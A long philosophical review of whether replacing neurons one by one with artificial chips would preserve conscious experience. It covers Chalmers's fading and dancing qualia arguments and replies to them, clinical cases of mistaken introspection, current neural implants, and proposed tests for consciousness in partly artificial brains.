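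Chalmers also considers it bizarre that a field of experience could blink on and off at the flip of a switch. Mogensen is less sure, because some researchers think ordinary perception consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If so, everybody's experience blinks on and off, and nobody notices because there is no one to register a gap while it lasts. This is only a hypothesis, but it makes unnoticed blinking less bizarre than Chalmers suggests.

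### Mogensen's third possibility

Mogensen himself proposes that in the middle of the series there is no fact about whether the patient has any experience, so her experience neither fades nor switches off. His proposal depends on two assumptions.

Consciousness may have vague boundaries. Suppose that a particular experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. The term "brain activity" is vague about how much of a system must be living tissue for its activity to count. Halfway through replacing a brain with AI components, there may be no fact about whether the patient's head contains brain activity or some other kind, and so no fact about whether the patient is having the experience.

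The second assumption is that conscious brain activity is holistic. An experience of a basketball game depends on one large pattern that binds together activity across the brain, and the parts of that pattern are conscious only because they belong to it. The chips preserve the overall pattern, so the patient never has a different pattern that would give her a fainter experience, and she has either the original experience or none.

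Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle stands on the pedestal, but it is still determinate that no bronze of anyone else does.

Some theories of vagueness allow degrees of truth, so that a sentence is truer if more of the acceptable ways to make its vague terms precise would make it true. Suppose that "brain activity" could reasonably require anything from 20 to 80 per cent living neurons, with the possible thresholds spread evenly across that range. If the patient has *x* per cent living neurons, and *x* is in that range, she meets (*x* − 20)/60 of the thresholds. These invented figures illustrate what Mogensen's account implies at five points in the series.

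| Neurons replaced | Does she have the original vivid experience? | Share of thresholds on which she does | Does she have a fainter experience instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | 100% | No |
| 35% | Indeterminate | 75% | No |
| 50% | Indeterminate | 50% | No |
| 65% | Indeterminate | 25% | No |
| 100% | No | 0% | No |

The last column shows how Mogensen avoids a case like Joe's. It is never true that the patient has a pale experience and believes it is vivid. At 50 per cent she may wrongly believe that she is definitely conscious, but he argues that this contradicts no known rule. Chalmers's premise generalizes from beings who are definitely conscious, and there is no uncontroversial example of a being who is neither definitely conscious nor definitely unconscious.

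Many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, find it obvious that no being could be borderline conscious. Mogensen replies that life evolved gradually from single cells, so a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious creatures would be incredible. He adds that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question against anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is vague. This is a good reply to someone who relies only on intuition, but it doesn't resolve the difficulty that the dentist's drill raised for Papineau's view. At the halfway stage, there might be no fact about whether the patient felt pain.

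#### Replacing the visual neurons first

The second assumption is easier to reject. Suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode what the patient sees, and no others. A biological naturalist would presumably say that she now hears, smells and feels as before but has no visual experience. She would still report seeing bright uniforms, so she would be just as mistaken as Joe.

Mogensen has to deny that this would happen. On his account, the neurons for hearing and smell produce no experience by themselves, so her hearing can't remain definitely conscious while her visual experience disappears. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, she has the entire original experience, including the colours. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, it is also indeterminate whether she experiences anything at all.

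This seems to imply that people who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex have no experience either. Mogensen answers that their brains produce a complete pattern of living activity that contains no visual information. The patient's pattern does contain visual information, but chips carry it, so it is doubtful whether the pattern counts as brain activity.

Holism is controversial, but it explains why everything a person experiences at one moment belongs to a single overall experience. Chalmers accepts a version of it, with some caveats, so he cannot easily reject Mogensen's proposal for relying on it. A defender of the fading argument could adopt a local theory, such as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, which holds that activity confined to the back of the brain can be a visual experience by itself. But then a healthy person could have visual experiences that never reach the processes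 she uses for introspection and report, so local theories also weaken Chalmers's premise.

#### Fainter and fainter handwriting

Some philosophers think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. On their view, replacing one particular neuron would end the patient's brain activity, and her experience would stop with it. Mogensen thinks even this is less absurd than it sounds.

He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. However faint it is, the last legible sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow. Likewise, an experience might keep representing bright uniforms until it is too degraded to represent anything.

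The patient would be unlikely to notice the decline. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly end up attending to the blue of the sky. If introspection usually works this way, we learn from it what an experience represents but little about the condition of the experience itself. The handwriting analogy helps explain how the loss could be sudden, but it does not show that experiences degrade as handwriting does.

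Mogensen's proposal is therefore a serious way to resist the argument, though it depends on two disputed assumptions. It is no comfort to the patient, because if it describes her correctly, she definitely has no experience by December.

### Less experience of the same kind

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests another way for experience to decline without anyone noticing. He argues that two brains in exactly the same state of severe pain have twice as much pain between them as one would alone, since otherwise creating the second would do no harm. Each brain's pain feels just as it would if the other did not exist, so the amount of an experience can differ while its quality stays the same.

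Bostrom then argues that the amount of experience can be a fraction. He assumes that running a certain program on a reliable computer produces one conscious mind. He imagines running it on a computer with unreliable parts, each giving the correct output with a probability of, say, 99 per cent, and considers a run in which every part happens to behave correctly. He then makes the parts more and more random, always considering a lucky run, until they produce pure noise that happens to match the program. At that point nothing is running the program. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience falls as the parts become more random, so that a run might produce 0.85 of a mind. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of randomness or becomes fainter along the way.

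If this happened to Joe, he would still see bright red and his headache would hurt just as much. There would be less of both experiences, in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do. Joe would not be mistaken about his experience, because its quality would not have changed.

Mogensen replies that Bostrom still has to say what happens at the end of the series. Either the quality of experience is preserved throughout and Robot is conscious, or it is preserved until the last step, when experience suddenly stops. Bostrom could answer that the last step removes only a tiny amount of experience, a much smaller loss than that of a whole mind.

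A more serious problem is that Bostrom's examples do not apply to chips that work reliably. He assumes that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and he reduces the quantity of experience by making the parts unreliable. The patient's chips are reliable, so on his assumption she should lose no experience. A biological naturalist could borrow his idea of quantity of experience and claim that silicon reduces it, but would need a separate reason for that claim. Bostrom says only that he has undermined one argument for organizational invariance, and that the principle may be plausible on other grounds.

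### Missing a change from red to blue

Chalmers's dancing qualia argument depends on a related premise, that an attentive, rational person would notice a large change in her experience. Schwitzgebel's explanation applies here too. If the switch replaces only the circuit responsible for seeing red, the introspection module receives the same signal before and after the flip.

A person's experience might instead depend on the state of the introspection module itself. The switch would then have to exchange a living module for a silicon one, and both would represent the apple as red. Schwitzgebel thinks the person might have no concept or memory with which to notice the difference. People already miss small differences, such as when a shade of maroon looks very slightly different after a blink. He acknowledges that red and blue differ much more than two maroons do, but argues that the person would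 miss the change for a similar reason.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* (1998) that Chalmers uses an expression in two different senses in this argument. They hold that the argument therefore fails to make organizational invariance plausible, and that this flaw cannot be repaired.

The phrase "my experience changes" can mean that a person experiences red and then blue, or that she experiences the apple turning from red to blue. The switch produces the first kind of change, but only the second would obviously be absurd to miss. Chalmers can reply that in ordinary life, when someone is staring at the apple, the first kind brings the second with it. That is true, but ordinary changes of colour, unlike the switch, also alter the signals reaching the rest of the brain.

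Aides questions whether the flip would go unnoticed. If brains are partly random, the living circuit and its silicon copy will drift into slightly different states, and switching rapidly between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. He compares this to alternating the frames of two similar videos, which can look wrong even if each video looks fine. This might happen, but two living copies of the circuit would drift apart in the same way. A person who noticed the switching would have detected a mismatch in timing or output, and she could not conclude from it whether silicon supports experience.

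### People who are wrong about what they see and do

Neurologists have known for more than a century that people can be badly mistaken about their own condition. In 1899 Gabriel Anton described Ursula Mercz, a 56-year-old seamstress who was blind because of brain damage and did not realize it, although she knew she had trouble finding words. Doctors now call the denial of such blindness Anton syndrome.

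Chalmers argues that patients who deny their blindness are no longer fully rational. Once the processes that form beliefs have broken down, he says, "anything goes", and a person might equally believe that he is Napoleon. This argument is too quick, because Mercz was wrong about her sight but could still recognize another problem. A person can therefore be wrong about one part of her mental life without being generally irrational. Mogensen notes that Chalmers has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness would be so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which is a real condition.

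These patients may also be only partly wrong about their experience. In 1995 Georg Goldenberg and colleagues described a patient who had lost almost all of her primary visual cortex and initially denied being blind. She could still form mental images, and they suggested that she was mistaking these for sight. If so, she was having some kind of visual experience, as she believed, but was wrong about where it came from.

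Some people with a paralysed arm or leg insist that they can move it. Bernhard Baier and Hans-Otto Karnath (2005) examined 128 people with weakness or paralysis on one side after a recent stroke, and found that, by a strict test, about 10 per cent were unaware of it. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) studied eight people with paralysis on the left side, four of whom denied it. The researchers placed a realistic rubber hand where each person's left hand would be. The four who denied their paralysis were more likely than the others to report movement when they had intended to move, even though the rubber hand lay still.

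This resembles Schwitzgebel's explanation of Joe. People seem to judge whether they are moving partly from a signal that normally accompanies movement, and that signal can persist after the movement is lost. But these people are wrong about whether a limb is moving, which others can observe, and they may well experience moving it.

Blindsight is the opposite case, in which people respond to things they say they can't see. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues reported that a patient known as D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation, could point to lights in a region where he said he saw nothing. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described T.N., who was blind after two strokes but walked along a cluttered corridor without hitting anything. If these patients see nothing in the affected region, they are unlike Joe because they are correct about their experience.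 If they have faint visual experience and deny it, as Phillips argues about blindsight, their introspection is unreliable, but they underestimate their experience rather than overestimating it as Joe does.

#### Healthy people

Healthy people also miss large changes, a failure psychologists call change blindness. Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin (1998) had an experimenter ask pedestrians for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place behind it. Eight of the 15 pedestrians kept talking without noticing the switch. This result does not contradict Chalmers's premise, because the pedestrians' attention was probably on the directions. Their mistake was also about who they were talking to, and not obviously about their own experience.

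A study by Michael Cohen, Thomas Botch and Caroline Robertson (2020) comes closer to Joe's case. People looked around real-world scenes in a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The researchers removed colour from the edges of the view, keeping it only around the point where each person was looking. Almost a third did not notice when less than 5 per cent of the display was in colour. Other participants deliberately attended to the edges and still tended to miss the loss of colour across large parts of the scene.

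These people were healthy and rational, and they apparently believed they were seeing a colourful world when most of the scene was grey. Perhaps their brains filled in the missing colour, in which case their reports were accurate. If their experience was mostly grey, they were wrong about much of it, though still right about the centre of their view. They could also have checked by moving their attention or comparing the scene with a fully coloured one, whereas nothing Joe could do would reveal his mistake.

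#### Damaged functions and intact ones

The clinical cases show that beliefs about experience come from brain processes that can go wrong, sometimes without the person suspecting anything. This counts against any claim that people are always right about their own minds. It bears only partly on Chalmers's premise, because all these patients have damaged functions. Mercz could not have said what colour a uniform was, and the paralysed patients could not lift their arms, whereas Joe can do everything he did before.

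The lack of any patient like Joe in the medical literature is not good evidence for the premise either. Doctors discovered that Mercz was wrong about her sight because she failed their vision tests. Someone who was equally wrong about her experience but passed every test would seem healthy, so no doctor would have a reason to write about her.

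## Whether an artificial part can do everything a neuron does

The patient with the chips can pass every test only if her chips do everything her neurons did. In his thought experiments, Chalmers stipulates that they do. A real chip would have to do much more than pass on electrical pulses, and some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that anything except a neuron, or something very like one, could do this.

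### What a neuron does

A typical neuron in the cortex receives signals at thousands of synapses, where other neurons release chemicals onto its branches, called dendrites. In the simplest models, the neuron adds up these inputs and fires a pulse, or spike, when the total passes a threshold. Real dendrites also process signals locally. Cao (2022) points out in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that some dendrites produce their own spikes and release chemicals nearby, but rarely if ever affect the cell body. A chip that copied only the neuron's main output would leave out these signals.

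Other signals travel outside synapses. Dopamine and noradrenaline act across large areas of the brain. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through cell membranes and affects how readily synapses change. Blood vessels and glial cells also release and absorb it, so it connects the brain's signalling with its blood supply. ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, also acts as a signal between them. Neurons can also influence their neighbours through the electric fields they produce.

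Glial cells do more than support neurons. Cao cites evidence that astrocytes, one type of glial cell, help regulate synapses and directly control some behaviour in fruit flies, including startle responses. A chip that replaced a neuron would have to exchange signals with these cells.

A neuron also changes through use. Its synapses strengthen and weaken, and it may respond differently to a repeated stimulus. Godfrey-Smith regards this variation as raw material for learning. Cao counts a neuron's changes to itself among its outputs, because they affect how it will respond later. A chip that matched a neuron perfectly at first but never changed would soon stop matching it.

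A neuron also repairs itself and regulates its own metabolism. A chip could run on electricity instead of sugar, but it would have to reproduce any effect that metabolism has on signalling.

### Imitating one neuron's spikes

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) measured how complicated an artificial network must be to imitate just the electrical part of what a neuron does. They fed random patterns of synaptic input to a detailed computer model of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, recorded the model's voltage and spikes, and trained artificial networks to predict both, one millisecond at a time.

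For a simple model neuron, which just adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the detailed model neuron, only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good fit. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the neuron's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it would assign a higher spike probability to the first about 99 per cent of the time.

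Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass more or less current depending on the voltage around them, so each synapse's effect depends on the activity of its neighbours. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, reports that five to eight layers were needed with these receptors and only one hidden layer without them. Seven is therefore only a rough measure of a neuron's complexity. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original network came close to its best performance with only four layers. The seven-layer version has 9.2 million adjustable parameters.

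Human neurons appear to be harder to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) reviews models built using tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. Networks of every depth tested imitated the human neurons less accurately than the equivalent rat neurons. The models also suggest that a human neuron can produce about 25 independent local spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 for a rat neuron. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, so giving each one its own network of 9.2 million parameters would take about 150 quadrillion parameters.

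The accuracy figures are weaker evidence that a chip could replace a neuron than they seem, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds. A chip that wrongly fired in just 0.2 per cent of them would add about two spikes a second, and many cortical neurons fire only a few times a second. The network was also imitating a simulation with fixed synapses, no nitric oxide and no glia, so matching a living cell would be harder.

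But the study's trained network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, which had to solve thousands of equations. If only the spikes matter, a chip may be able to skip simulating much of the physics that produces them.

### Why a substitute might have to resemble a neuron

Cao doubts that only the spikes matter. Evolution built new functions on top of old ones, so the brain's parts came to depend on one another in many ways that a designer would have avoided. In her view, the more jobs a part does, the fewer materials can do all of them. A doorstop can be made from many materials, but far fewer would work if it also had to conduct electricity and dissolve in water.

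Nitric oxide is one of Cao's main examples. Because the gas spreads through cells in every direction, a silicon substitute would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. The substitute could instead simulate the gas, but it would have to keep up with the living tissue around it. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computation.

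Godfrey-Smith goes further and questions the idea of a perfect functional duplicate, arguing that two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. If a process in the chip takes a millisecond longer than it did in the neuron, or two processes fall slightly out of step, it makes little sense to ask whether the chip still performs "the same" function, because the answer depends on how finely we describe the function. Behaviour has the same problem, since nobody lifts an arm to exactly the same height twice.

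He expects chips to behave differently from neurons partly because engineers design computers to change as little as possible with ordinary use, whereas neurons change whenever they are active. He therefore thinks that Chalmers's switch between a living circuit and its silicon copy would change thought and behaviour at some level of detail. But he accepts that this doesn't show the differences are important, and that a computer might still reproduce everything that matters much.

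Seth, who doubts that anyone could separate what a neuron does from what it's made of, uses both arguments. He complains that people imagine a perfect silicon neuron and then draw conclusions about the real world, even though there are good reasons to think such a neuron couldn't exist.

Seth also describes a way to investigate how much detail matters. If scientists can predict a brain's large-scale activity from its earlier large-scale activity, and adding facts about individual molecules never improves the prediction, then a substitute could ignore the molecules as far as that activity is concerned. Engineers build computers to work like this, which is why programmers needn't think about individual electrons. He suspects that brains work like this only partly, or not at all, but researchers now have mathematical measures that could help them find out.

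Energy may also limit the choice of materials. In *Energy requirements undermine substrate independence and mind-body functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information count against the idea that minds can run on any suitable material. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a chip needed far more power than the neuron it replaced, billions of them would overheat the patient's head. The chips could sit outside the skull, but their signals would then take longer to arrive, and the chips have to match the neurons' timing, among other things.

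In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to explain experience through metabolism, largely because of metabolism's nature and modular organization. If the processes that keep a neuron alive are fairly self-contained, engineers might be able to leave some of them out of an artificial one. They would still have to account for molecules like ATP, which both supply energy and carry signals.

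### Parra's stronger claim

In *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, Parra (2025) rejects the replacement argument, which he used to rely on as a reason to care about digital minds. He thinks it fails because it depends on what Stuart Hameroff calls "cartoon neurons", simple switches that add up inputs and fire. He thinks anyone who wants to ignore the rest of what neurons do has to show that it doesn't matter.

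Parra doesn't think adding the missing detail to a simulation would solve the problem either. A simulation that leaves out individual atoms can accurately predict how water flows, but not what happens when someone fires a beam of electrons through it. He concludes that a full copy would have to include the deepest level of physics. Speed matters too, because a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognize a pedestrian doesn't do the same job as one that takes milliseconds. Slowing everything down equally would preserve the relative timing, but he thinks simulating even some simple systems in full detail would take longer than the age of the universe.

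Parra is right that a simulation has to cover the conditions in which people will use it. But the patient's chips don't have to behave like neurons under an electron beam, because her neurons were never exposed to one. His standard is also too strict. No two neurons match down to the deepest level of physics, and even a single neuron doesn't match itself from one second to the next. If equivalence required such a match, the patient's own neurons would not be equivalent to themselves a second later, yet she stays conscious.

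He has better evidence from an experiment with xenon, an anaesthetic. He reports that xenon is much less effective when its nuclei have a quantum property called spin. If that result holds up, a difference inside an atom's nucleus can affect whether an animal stays conscious. It wouldn't show that a replacement neuron needs any particular nuclear property, because the difference may work through an effect that a chip could reproduce.

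Mitchell Porter, a commenter, shares some of Parra's doubts about computational theories but objects to this argument. He says extra processes in neurons show only that the simulation must be a little more fine-grained than people used to think. Parra disputes "a little more" and says that if consciousness is itself a physical substance or field, a simulation that leaves out the finer levels won't be that substance. This reply assumes that experience depends on the substrate, but the original question was whether a chip could do what a neuron does.

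### How close is close enough

Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine what the person is disposed to do, and he argues in *The Conscious Mind* that for this purpose "a close approximation is as good as the real thing". Neurons are noisy, so one might, for example, respond to the same touch with anything from 8 to 12 spikes. If a chip fires 9 times when the neuron would have fired 11, its response is still one the neuron could have given.

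Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single responses. A living neuron keeps changing with use, so after a month its range might be 10 to 14, while the chip's is still 8 to 12. The defender can fairly reply that the chip should change through use as well, but then engineers have to copy the rules by which a neuron changes, which they understand less well than they understand spikes.

Noise also hides some errors better than others. Suppose that *n* chips each make independent errors of typical size *e*, and all share a bias *b* because they have the same design. The typical error in their average output is

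√(*b*² + *e*²/*n*)

If 10,000 chips make independent errors of one spike each, the errors mostly cancel and their average is off by about a hundredth of a spike, whereas a bias of a tenth of a spike shared by every chip remains in the average in full. The brain's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate billions of chips with the same small flaw.

People also survive the loss of many neurons. In 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a French civil servant whose skull was largely filled with fluid, with only a thin layer of brain around it. He had a family and held down his job, although his IQ was 75. Such cases suggest that the brain can adapt to large changes if they happen slowly. But some of his brain tissue may have been compressed rather than lost, and a missing neuron may do less harm than a faulty one. In epilepsy, for instance, neurons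 that fire at the wrong times can disrupt healthy ones.

The best reply to Godfrey-Smith is that the differences he predicts may be too small. Joe might move his arm a millisecond late but still sincerely insist that the uniforms he experiences as faded pink are bright red. He would no longer be an exact isomorph of Chalmers, but he would be almost as hard to believe in as the original Joe. To rule out such a case, Godfrey-Smith needs the chips to change what people think and say about their experience, or at least the processes behind those thoughts and reports. Differences of a few milliseconds might add up to such a change, but he hasn't shown that they would.

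Block also thinks some of the ways neurons affect each other, such as the slow spread of chemicals between cells, may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time and in a small space. But his objection to Chalmers doesn't depend on this, so it would still hold after an engineering breakthrough, whereas Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's objections might not.

### A true principle that might not apply

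Cao, like Mogensen, separates whether organizational invariance is true from whether anyone could build an isomorph. In her example, the brain's greyish-pink colour contributes nothing to how it works. But probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a green duplicate is probably impossible even though colour is irrelevant to the mind. Likewise, a silicon duplicate could be impossible even if the material itself is irrelevant to the mind.

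In that case organizational invariance could be true and still apply only to replacements made of living neurons, not to the patient's chips. The principle also doesn't cover approximate copies, and any device surgeons implant will be one. To reassure her, Chalmers would also have to claim that small differences in organization make only small differences to experience. This is plausible, and the case of the imperfect Joe supports it, but she would still need to know how large the differences in her own chips were.

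Making the chips finer might solve the problem. Engineers could add gas sensors throughout each chip, then chemical stores, then parts that grow and repair themselves. If every addition turned out to be necessary, they would build something close to an artificial cell. It would probably have many of a neuron's limits, which might disappoint people who want to leave biology behind.

### What exists in 2026

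Cao mainly doubts that the whole brain could be replaced. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about replacing narrow abilities in restricted conditions, as existing implants do, because fewer properties matter there.

| Technology | What it does to tissue | Distance from the thought experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | Bypasses damaged cells in the ear and stimulates a nerve | Far: it replaces no part of the brain |
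| Hippocampal memory prosthesis | Reads from and stimulates living neurons | Closer in method, but the neurons stay in place |
| Neuralink's implant | Reads from the motor cortex | Far: it sends the brain's signals to a computer |
| Artificial neurons | Some read from or stimulate living cells in experiments | Close in aim, but they copy only a few of a neuron's functions |
| Grown living tissue | Adds neurons or fills a gap left by lost ones | Closest to real replacement, but not artificial and not a copy |

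A cochlear implant does the job of thousands of sensory cells in the inner ear by turning sound into electrical pulses and delivering them to the auditory nerve through up to about two dozen electrodes. More than a million people worldwide had received one by 2022. Many who had lost their hearing as adults say that voices sound robotic at first and become more natural over months, as the brain learns to use the new signals. This shows that electronics can supply the input for a conscious experience, but not that they can take over the brain's part in producing one, because the neurons that process the sound are all still biological.

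The hippocampal prosthesis comes closer to what Moravec's robot surgeon does. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus. They built a mathematical model that used the activity of one group of neurons to predict how another group would fire, and used its predictions to stimulate the hippocampus while patients memorized images. Performance improved by 37 per cent on a short-term memory task and by 35 per cent on a later test.

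Brent Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried a related method in 14 adults, using stimulation patterns meant to help them remember particular kinds of image. Memory changed significantly in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and image type, improving in nearly two-thirds of those and worsening in the rest. A faithful replacement for a patient's neurons shouldn't make memory worse that often. The prosthesis also adds signals to a working hippocampus, so it hasn't been tested as a substitute for one.

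Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had enrolled in its trials, up from 12 in September 2025. Its implant has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 16 million neurons in the cortex. The trials mainly let paralysed people control computers and other devices. *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported* points out that research participants played computer games by thought more than 20 years ago. The company is also developing an implant that would send signals into the brain, stimulating the visual cortex of blind people.

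The same essay mentions hundreds of blind people whose eye implants are useless or failing because the manufacturers went out of business. The patient with the chips would be worse off if her manufacturer closed, because she would have no neurons to fall back on.

Laboratories have also built artificial neurons that imitate living ones more directly. *Optimal solid state neurons* (Kamal Abu-Hassan and colleagues, 2019) describes silicon circuits that responded to injected currents almost exactly as two types of rat neuron did. *A chemically mediated artificial neuron* (Ting Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that detects dopamine, adjusts its response and releases dopamine. The device exchanged chemical signals with living rat cells. In 2025, Shuai Fu and colleagues reported making artificial neurons that work at about the same low voltage as real ones, and connecting one to living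 heart cells.

These devices can match some of a neuron's electrical behaviour or use one of its chemicals. None combines thousands of changing synapses with the rest of a neuron's chemistry, and none has replaced a neuron in a person's brain.

In *Replacing Aging* (2020), the biologist Jean Hébert proposes exchanging ageing parts of the body for young ones, including the neocortex, which surgeons would replace little by little with new brain tissue. He hopes this would give the brain time to move its functions into the new tissue, as it sometimes moves language when a tumour grows slowly. Hébert joined the US health research agency ARPA-H in 2024, and the agency has since started a programme to repair damaged neocortex with grown tissue.

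Animal experiments suggest that new neurons can join an adult brain. Dennis Jgamadze and colleagues (2023) put clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells into damaged areas of rats' visual cortex. Within three months, some of the new neurons responded when the rats saw flashing lights or bars at particular angles. Viviane Tabar and colleagues (2025) transplanted neurons grown from stem cells into the brains of 12 patients with Parkinson's disease, and scans suggested that the cells survived and produced dopamine. Supplying missing dopamine is much easier than taking over someone's memories or experience of colour.

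Living replacement tissue would release nitric oxide, change its synapses and have a metabolism without anyone having to engineer these features. But the new neurons wouldn't arrive with the connections of the old ones, so they wouldn't be functional copies. The patient therefore couldn't rely on organizational invariance to conclude that her experiences would stay the same, even if biological naturalists were satisfied that she would still have some. Her remaining brain would have to train the new tissue to do what the old tissue did, and nobody has yet shown that a human cortex can do this.

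## Whether the loss could be tested for

If the chips make the patient a perfect functional isomorph of her old self, her answers in December will be the same whether or not she is conscious, and so will her scores on any test of memory, vision or attention. A cleverer examiner could not solve this problem. Neither could a machine that measured her brain activity instead, because empirical tests of consciousness all ultimately rely on reports and other behaviour, as Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) point out in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*. A monitor that estimates the depth of a coma from brain activity, for example, is useful only because researchers have compared its readings with how people behave. The chips might give an odd reading simply because they are not neurons.

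*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a separate test that Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed for machines. Developers keep an AI from learning what people say about consciousness, then see whether it easily grasps ideas such as life after death. The patient can't take this test, because she has spent a lifetime hearing people talk about these ideas.

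That leaves two possible sources of evidence. Imperfect chips might change what the patient says, or scientists might come to trust a theory of consciousness enough to check whether the chips meet its conditions.

### Schneider's chip test

Schneider (2016) describes a test, set in 2045, in which a patient stays awake while surgeons replace a part of her brain responsible for some aspect of consciousness, such as part of her visual field, with a chip. The patient then examines her own experience. If part of the scene has vanished, she will probably notice, which would be a sign that the chip is made of the wrong material. A single failure proves little, since the engineers may have made a mistake. But if they still fail after years of trying, Schneider thinks we should perhaps conclude that the material can't support consciousness.

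If the patient notices no loss, Schneider concludes that the material is suitable in principle, and the surgeons can move on to the next part. The result would apply only to the kind of chip they tested. It also wouldn't show that an AI made of such chips was conscious, because the AI might not be organized in the way consciousness requires.

Schneider doesn't assume that the chips will be functional isomorphs. They might be faster than neurons, or poor copies of them, so the patient's reports could change. But a report of loss would be hard to interpret, because it would show only that the chip had altered the signals reaching the rest of the patient's brain. That could happen if the material were suitable but the chip were badly designed, or if the chip didn't respond to nitric oxide as a neuron does. Years of failure would be a good reason to refuse the implant, but they might show only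 that silicon can't do a neuron's job.

It would be more revealing if a patient reported a loss even though her chip matched the old tissue on every measurement. Something the engineers had not measured, perhaps an electromagnetic field, would then be affecting what she said.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that the people who need the chip test have no reason to trust it. Optimists about silicon don't need it, because they already believe that a person with a fully artificial brain would be conscious. Sceptics want a test because they suspect that such a person could say "I'm still conscious" and be wrong, but the chip test relies on similar reports from people with partly artificial brains.

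A sceptic who thinks that a judgement about an experience contains the experience, and so can't be wrong, has to ask when the patient stopped introspecting. One who thinks that introspection can go wrong has to ask when it became unreliable. Replacing brain functions gradually doesn't help, since people sometimes miss a slow change more easily than a sudden one. The test would be safer if any loss were sure to come early, while most of the brain was still alive, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no good reason to expect that.

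They illustrate the problem with the imaginary introspection module that Schwitzgebel later used against Chalmers's fading qualia argument. In their version, surgeons magnetically suppress the region that normally produces thirst, and a chip answers the module's query instead. The patient concludes that she still feels thirsty, whether or not the chip produces thirst.

Schneider had answered an earlier version of this worry in 2016, when Schwitzgebel asked whether a chip could fool its owner. She called such a device a "sham qualia chip" and agreed that it would defeat the test. But she thought building one would take much extra engineering, so researchers would know they had done it. Schwitzgebel replied that a sham chip might be no harder to make than a genuine one. The thirst example supports him, because its engineers are trying to copy the region's signals, as they should for a good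 replacement, without meaning to deceive anyone.

A short calculation shows how much a report of no loss should persuade someone who is undecided. Let *R* be the report that nothing has changed, and *S* the claim that this kind of chip supports experience. The odds on *S* after the report are

odds after = odds before × *P*(*R* given *S*) / *P*(*R* given not-*S*)

Suppose the patient starts with even odds on *S* and expects a suitable chip to produce *R* 90 per cent of the time, with engineering faults preventing it otherwise. If she thinks there is an even chance that missing experience would disturb her reports, she should expect an unsuitable chip to produce *R* 45 per cent of the time, so observing *R* raises the odds on *S* to two to one. If she thinks her reports depend only on signals that the chip copies, she should expect *R* 90 per cent of the time from either kind of chip, and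 observing it leaves the odds even.

These figures are invented, but engineers could in principle record the chip's signals and compare them with those of the old tissue. If the two matched in every way that affects the rest of the brain, the engineers could predict the patient's report, and hearing it would tell them nothing new, as with Chalmers's switch. The chip test therefore mainly uses the patient's report to check the chip's signals.

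Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that replacing a brain one part at a time could still have some value as a check for someone who thinks consciousness depends on a particular kind of internal organization. An upload made in one step might behave like the original person but pass signals only forward, without the loops that brains have. Gradual replacement could reveal this difference, because each new part has to work with the living tissue around it.

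### A living hemisphere as witness

The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, at the University of Tokyo, proposes to keep half of the brain intact and let it judge the other half. He took the idea from Roger Sperry's work on split-brain patients, who had undergone surgery to cut the main connection between the hemispheres. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere then had its own stream of consciousness.

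In Watanabe's test, surgeons would replace one hemisphere with a device built according to some theory of consciousness. Each hemisphere normally handles the opposite half of the visual field, so a device replacing the right hemisphere would receive what lies to the person's left. According to OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the person then asks herself whether the two halves of the scene appear as a unified whole. If they do, Watanabe concludes that the device is conscious and that its consciousness has joined with the living hemisphere's.

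The connection would have to be extremely good. Watanabe's laboratory at the University of Tokyo proposes cutting the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres and inserting a flat array with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would help the cut fibres grow onto the array, which would read from and write to all the fibres needed to unite the two streams.

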